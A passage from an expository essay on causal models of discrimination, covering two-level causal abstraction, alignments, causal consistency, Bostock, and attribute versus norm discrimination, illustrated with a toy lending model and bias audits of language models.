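Weinberger admits that some signals can't be isolated. In 2017, academics staged the 2016 US presidential debate with the genders reversed, using actors who copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" and asked why he smiled so much. But people interpret a smile differently in a man and a woman, so a fair test might have to change the smiling too, and then perhaps every other gesture. If there is no end to the changes required, the question "how would people have treated Clinton as a man?" has no clear meaning.

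A lender's form with six fields is a good candidate for a causal test, much better than a long conversation in dialect, where almost every sentence could be a signal.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, think this reply avoids the problem. To keep race separate from its signals, Weinberger has to classify names, schools and social position as signals rather than parts of race. Race itself would then seem to consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, and people who accept the modularity argument reject such a thin account.

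### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues attribute the problem to both sides' assumption that all the variables belong in one causal graph. They instead use two graphs, at different levels of description.

In the example of Yablo's bird, the low-level model represents which shade the bird sees and whether it pecks. The high-level model represents only whether the object is red or blue and whether the bird pecks. An alignment, written τ, maps each low-level value to a high-level one, so crimson and scarlet map to red, and cyan and turquoise map to blue.

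An alignment can connect any two models, so it needs a further condition, called causal consistency. Setting the shade and then translating the result to the higher level must give the same answer as translating the shade first and intervening on the colour. For a low-level variable L, a high-level variable H and an outcome Y that both models share, this amounts to

Pr(Y | do(L = l)) = Pr(Y | do(H = τ(l))) for every value l.

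Red can count as the cause of a bird's pecking only if crimson and scarlet, which are both red, have the same effect on it. If the bird pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet, "red" would not consistently describe what makes it peck.

Race takes the place of colour, and the low-level model contains a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education, neighbourhood and so on. The alignment specifies which combinations of these features count as which race. Race causes an outcome if changing the low-level features enough to change the person's race would change the outcome. Changing race requires changing at least one of its constituents, just as turning a red object blue requires changing its shade. This is not a problem, because modularity has to hold only within each graph, and race and its constituents never appear in the same one.

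A résumé study then needs a second alignment, from all of a person's features to the few that appear on the page. If both alignments are consistent,

Pr(callback | do(race₁)) − Pr(callback | do(race₂)) = Pr(callback | do(résumé₁)) − Pr(callback | do(résumé₂)),

where race₁ is the most common race among the people who could have sent résumé₁, and likewise for race₂. The experiment measures the right-hand side. The left-hand side is a claim about race, and it is only as good as the assumption of consistency.

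### Why the choice of alignment changes the verdict

Suppose the lender's form includes a first name, which version B ignores. One theorist thinks names are part of what makes someone a member of group 1, but districts aren't. Another thinks having a typical name or living in D is enough for membership. Both theories are much too crude for any real group, but they show what an alignment does.

| Typical name | Lives in D | Version B's prediction | Group if only names count | Group if either counts |
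|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |

If only names count, the district is a separate variable and stays fixed when the group changes. Moving someone from group 0 to group 1 then doesn't change the prediction, so group membership doesn't cause low predictions.

If having either feature counts as membership, there are three ways to move someone from group 0 to group 1. One has no effect, and the other two each lower the prediction by 0.30. Membership now causes low predictions by most routes, even though the model and its outputs haven't changed. But this alignment isn't consistent. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, where the average effect is close to almost all of the individual effects, but here the average reduction of 0.20 is close to none of them. By contrast, a model that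 deducted 0.30 once for anyone with either feature would fit this alignment perfectly.

Researchers can test consistency, and existing audits already provide evidence about it. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, found that different cues for race often moved a model's answers in opposite directions. If all of those cues count as ways of changing a user's race, then "race" is not a causally consistent description of what changes these models' answers, and there is no single effect of race to report.

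Some of Kohler-Hausmann's worry remains, because a big enough intervention could change the alignment itself. If researchers flooded a city with applications from people called Jamal, recruiters might change their minds about how common the name is among Black applicants. Mossé and colleagues reply that an alignment can depend on how features are distributed, but that researchers can usually ignore this in a small experiment. This reply is less convincing for a language model whose outputs reach millions of people and may end up in later training text.

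### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Even a consistent alignment doesn't determine which comparison matters. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employer fired a man for being gay. The majority of the US Supreme Court called this sex discrimination because the employer would not have fired a woman for being attracted to men. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides imagined changing the employee's sex, but they disagreed about whether his sexual orientation should change with it.

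The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a circularity, raised by Hu, in testing whether someone was treated a certain way because of sex. Suppose a boss fires a woman for refusing his advances, and we ask whether he would have fired her if she had been a man. The answer is yes if we hold fixed that he is attracted to her, and no if we hold fixed that he is attracted to women. To choose between these, we seem to need to know already whether such a firing is because of sex, which is what the test was meant to tell us.

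Mossé and colleagues separate the decision about what constitutes the group from the decision about which of its members to compare, which the single graph combined. Suppose male and female actors attend job interviews in skirts and make-up. In a single graph, holding clothes fixed implies that they have nothing to do with gender, which is absurd. With two levels, a researcher can treat clothes as part of gender and still hold them fixed, in order to compare a man who breaks dress norms with a woman who follows them.

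If Jamal's résumé is identical to Greg's except for the name, it might describe a small and atypical group of Black applicants. An auditor can still defend the comparison by arguing that these applicants deserve the same chances as their white counterparts, but that is a moral premise. Finding no difference between the two résumés would show that there was no discrimination only if no other comparison mattered.

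Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that an empirical test of discrimination needs a sociological theory of what race is and a normative theory of fair treatment. Researchers need much the same two things to align the two-level model's levels and choose a comparison. The two sides are therefore closer than the original dispute suggests, and the model's main advantage is that it requires researchers to write down their assumptions.

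### A second causal question

Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman raised a related objection in 2020. They argue that when parents won't let their daughter Oona watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child", the explanation appeals to the norms attached to childhood, not to her age as an isolated fact. Such explanations seem to be constitutive, which would mean that causal models can't capture them.

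Mossé and colleagues answer that the sentence covers two causal claims with different contrasts. One is about whether Oona's parents would have let her watch if she had been an adult, with the social relations that adults have. This contrast changes her place within the alignment. The other changes the alignment itself, and is about whether they would have let her watch if supervising what children see weren't part of how we treat children.

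This gives two kinds of racial discrimination. In attribute discrimination, a person would have avoided worse treatment if her race had been different. In norm discrimination, she would have avoided it if race itself had been constituted differently. Mossé and colleagues don't choose between them.

In the lender example, the norm claim can be true of a group without being true of every member. If living in D were unrelated to belonging to group 1, a woman from group 1 who still lived there would see her prediction under version A rise from 0.40 to 0.50, because her address would no longer suggest her group. Version B would still give her 0.40. The gap between the groups' averages would disappear in both versions, so the norm claim is true of group 1 as a whole in both, but true of this woman only in version A.

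### Stating a causal claim in full

A claim that something caused a biased output should specify three things:

- **The contrast.** Say what would have been different, and from what. Bernstein uses the form "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*".
- **The level of description.** Say whether the cause is a feature of the input, an inferred group, a social category or a practice. If it is a social category, say which features make it up and which of them stayed fixed.
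- **The purpose.** Say whether the claim is meant to guide a repair, assign responsibility or explain a social pattern.

An engineer who wants to repair version A would say that the model gave this resident of D a 40% rather than a 60% chance of repaying because it put her probability of belonging to group 1 at 0.8 rather than 0.2. For version B, the engineer would say that the model gave her a 40% rather than a 60% chance because it deducted 0.30 for her district rather than 0.10. The applicant and both predictions are the same in the two versions, but the engineer has to fix the estimate of her group membership in A and the deduction for her district in B.

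A city official might instead ask why members of group 1 get worse predictions on average. For both versions, one correct answer is that the groups live in different districts, which makes the average gap 0.18 rather than zero. That answer could support a change in housing policy, but it wouldn't excuse the lender, who could remove two thirds of the gap even if nobody moved.
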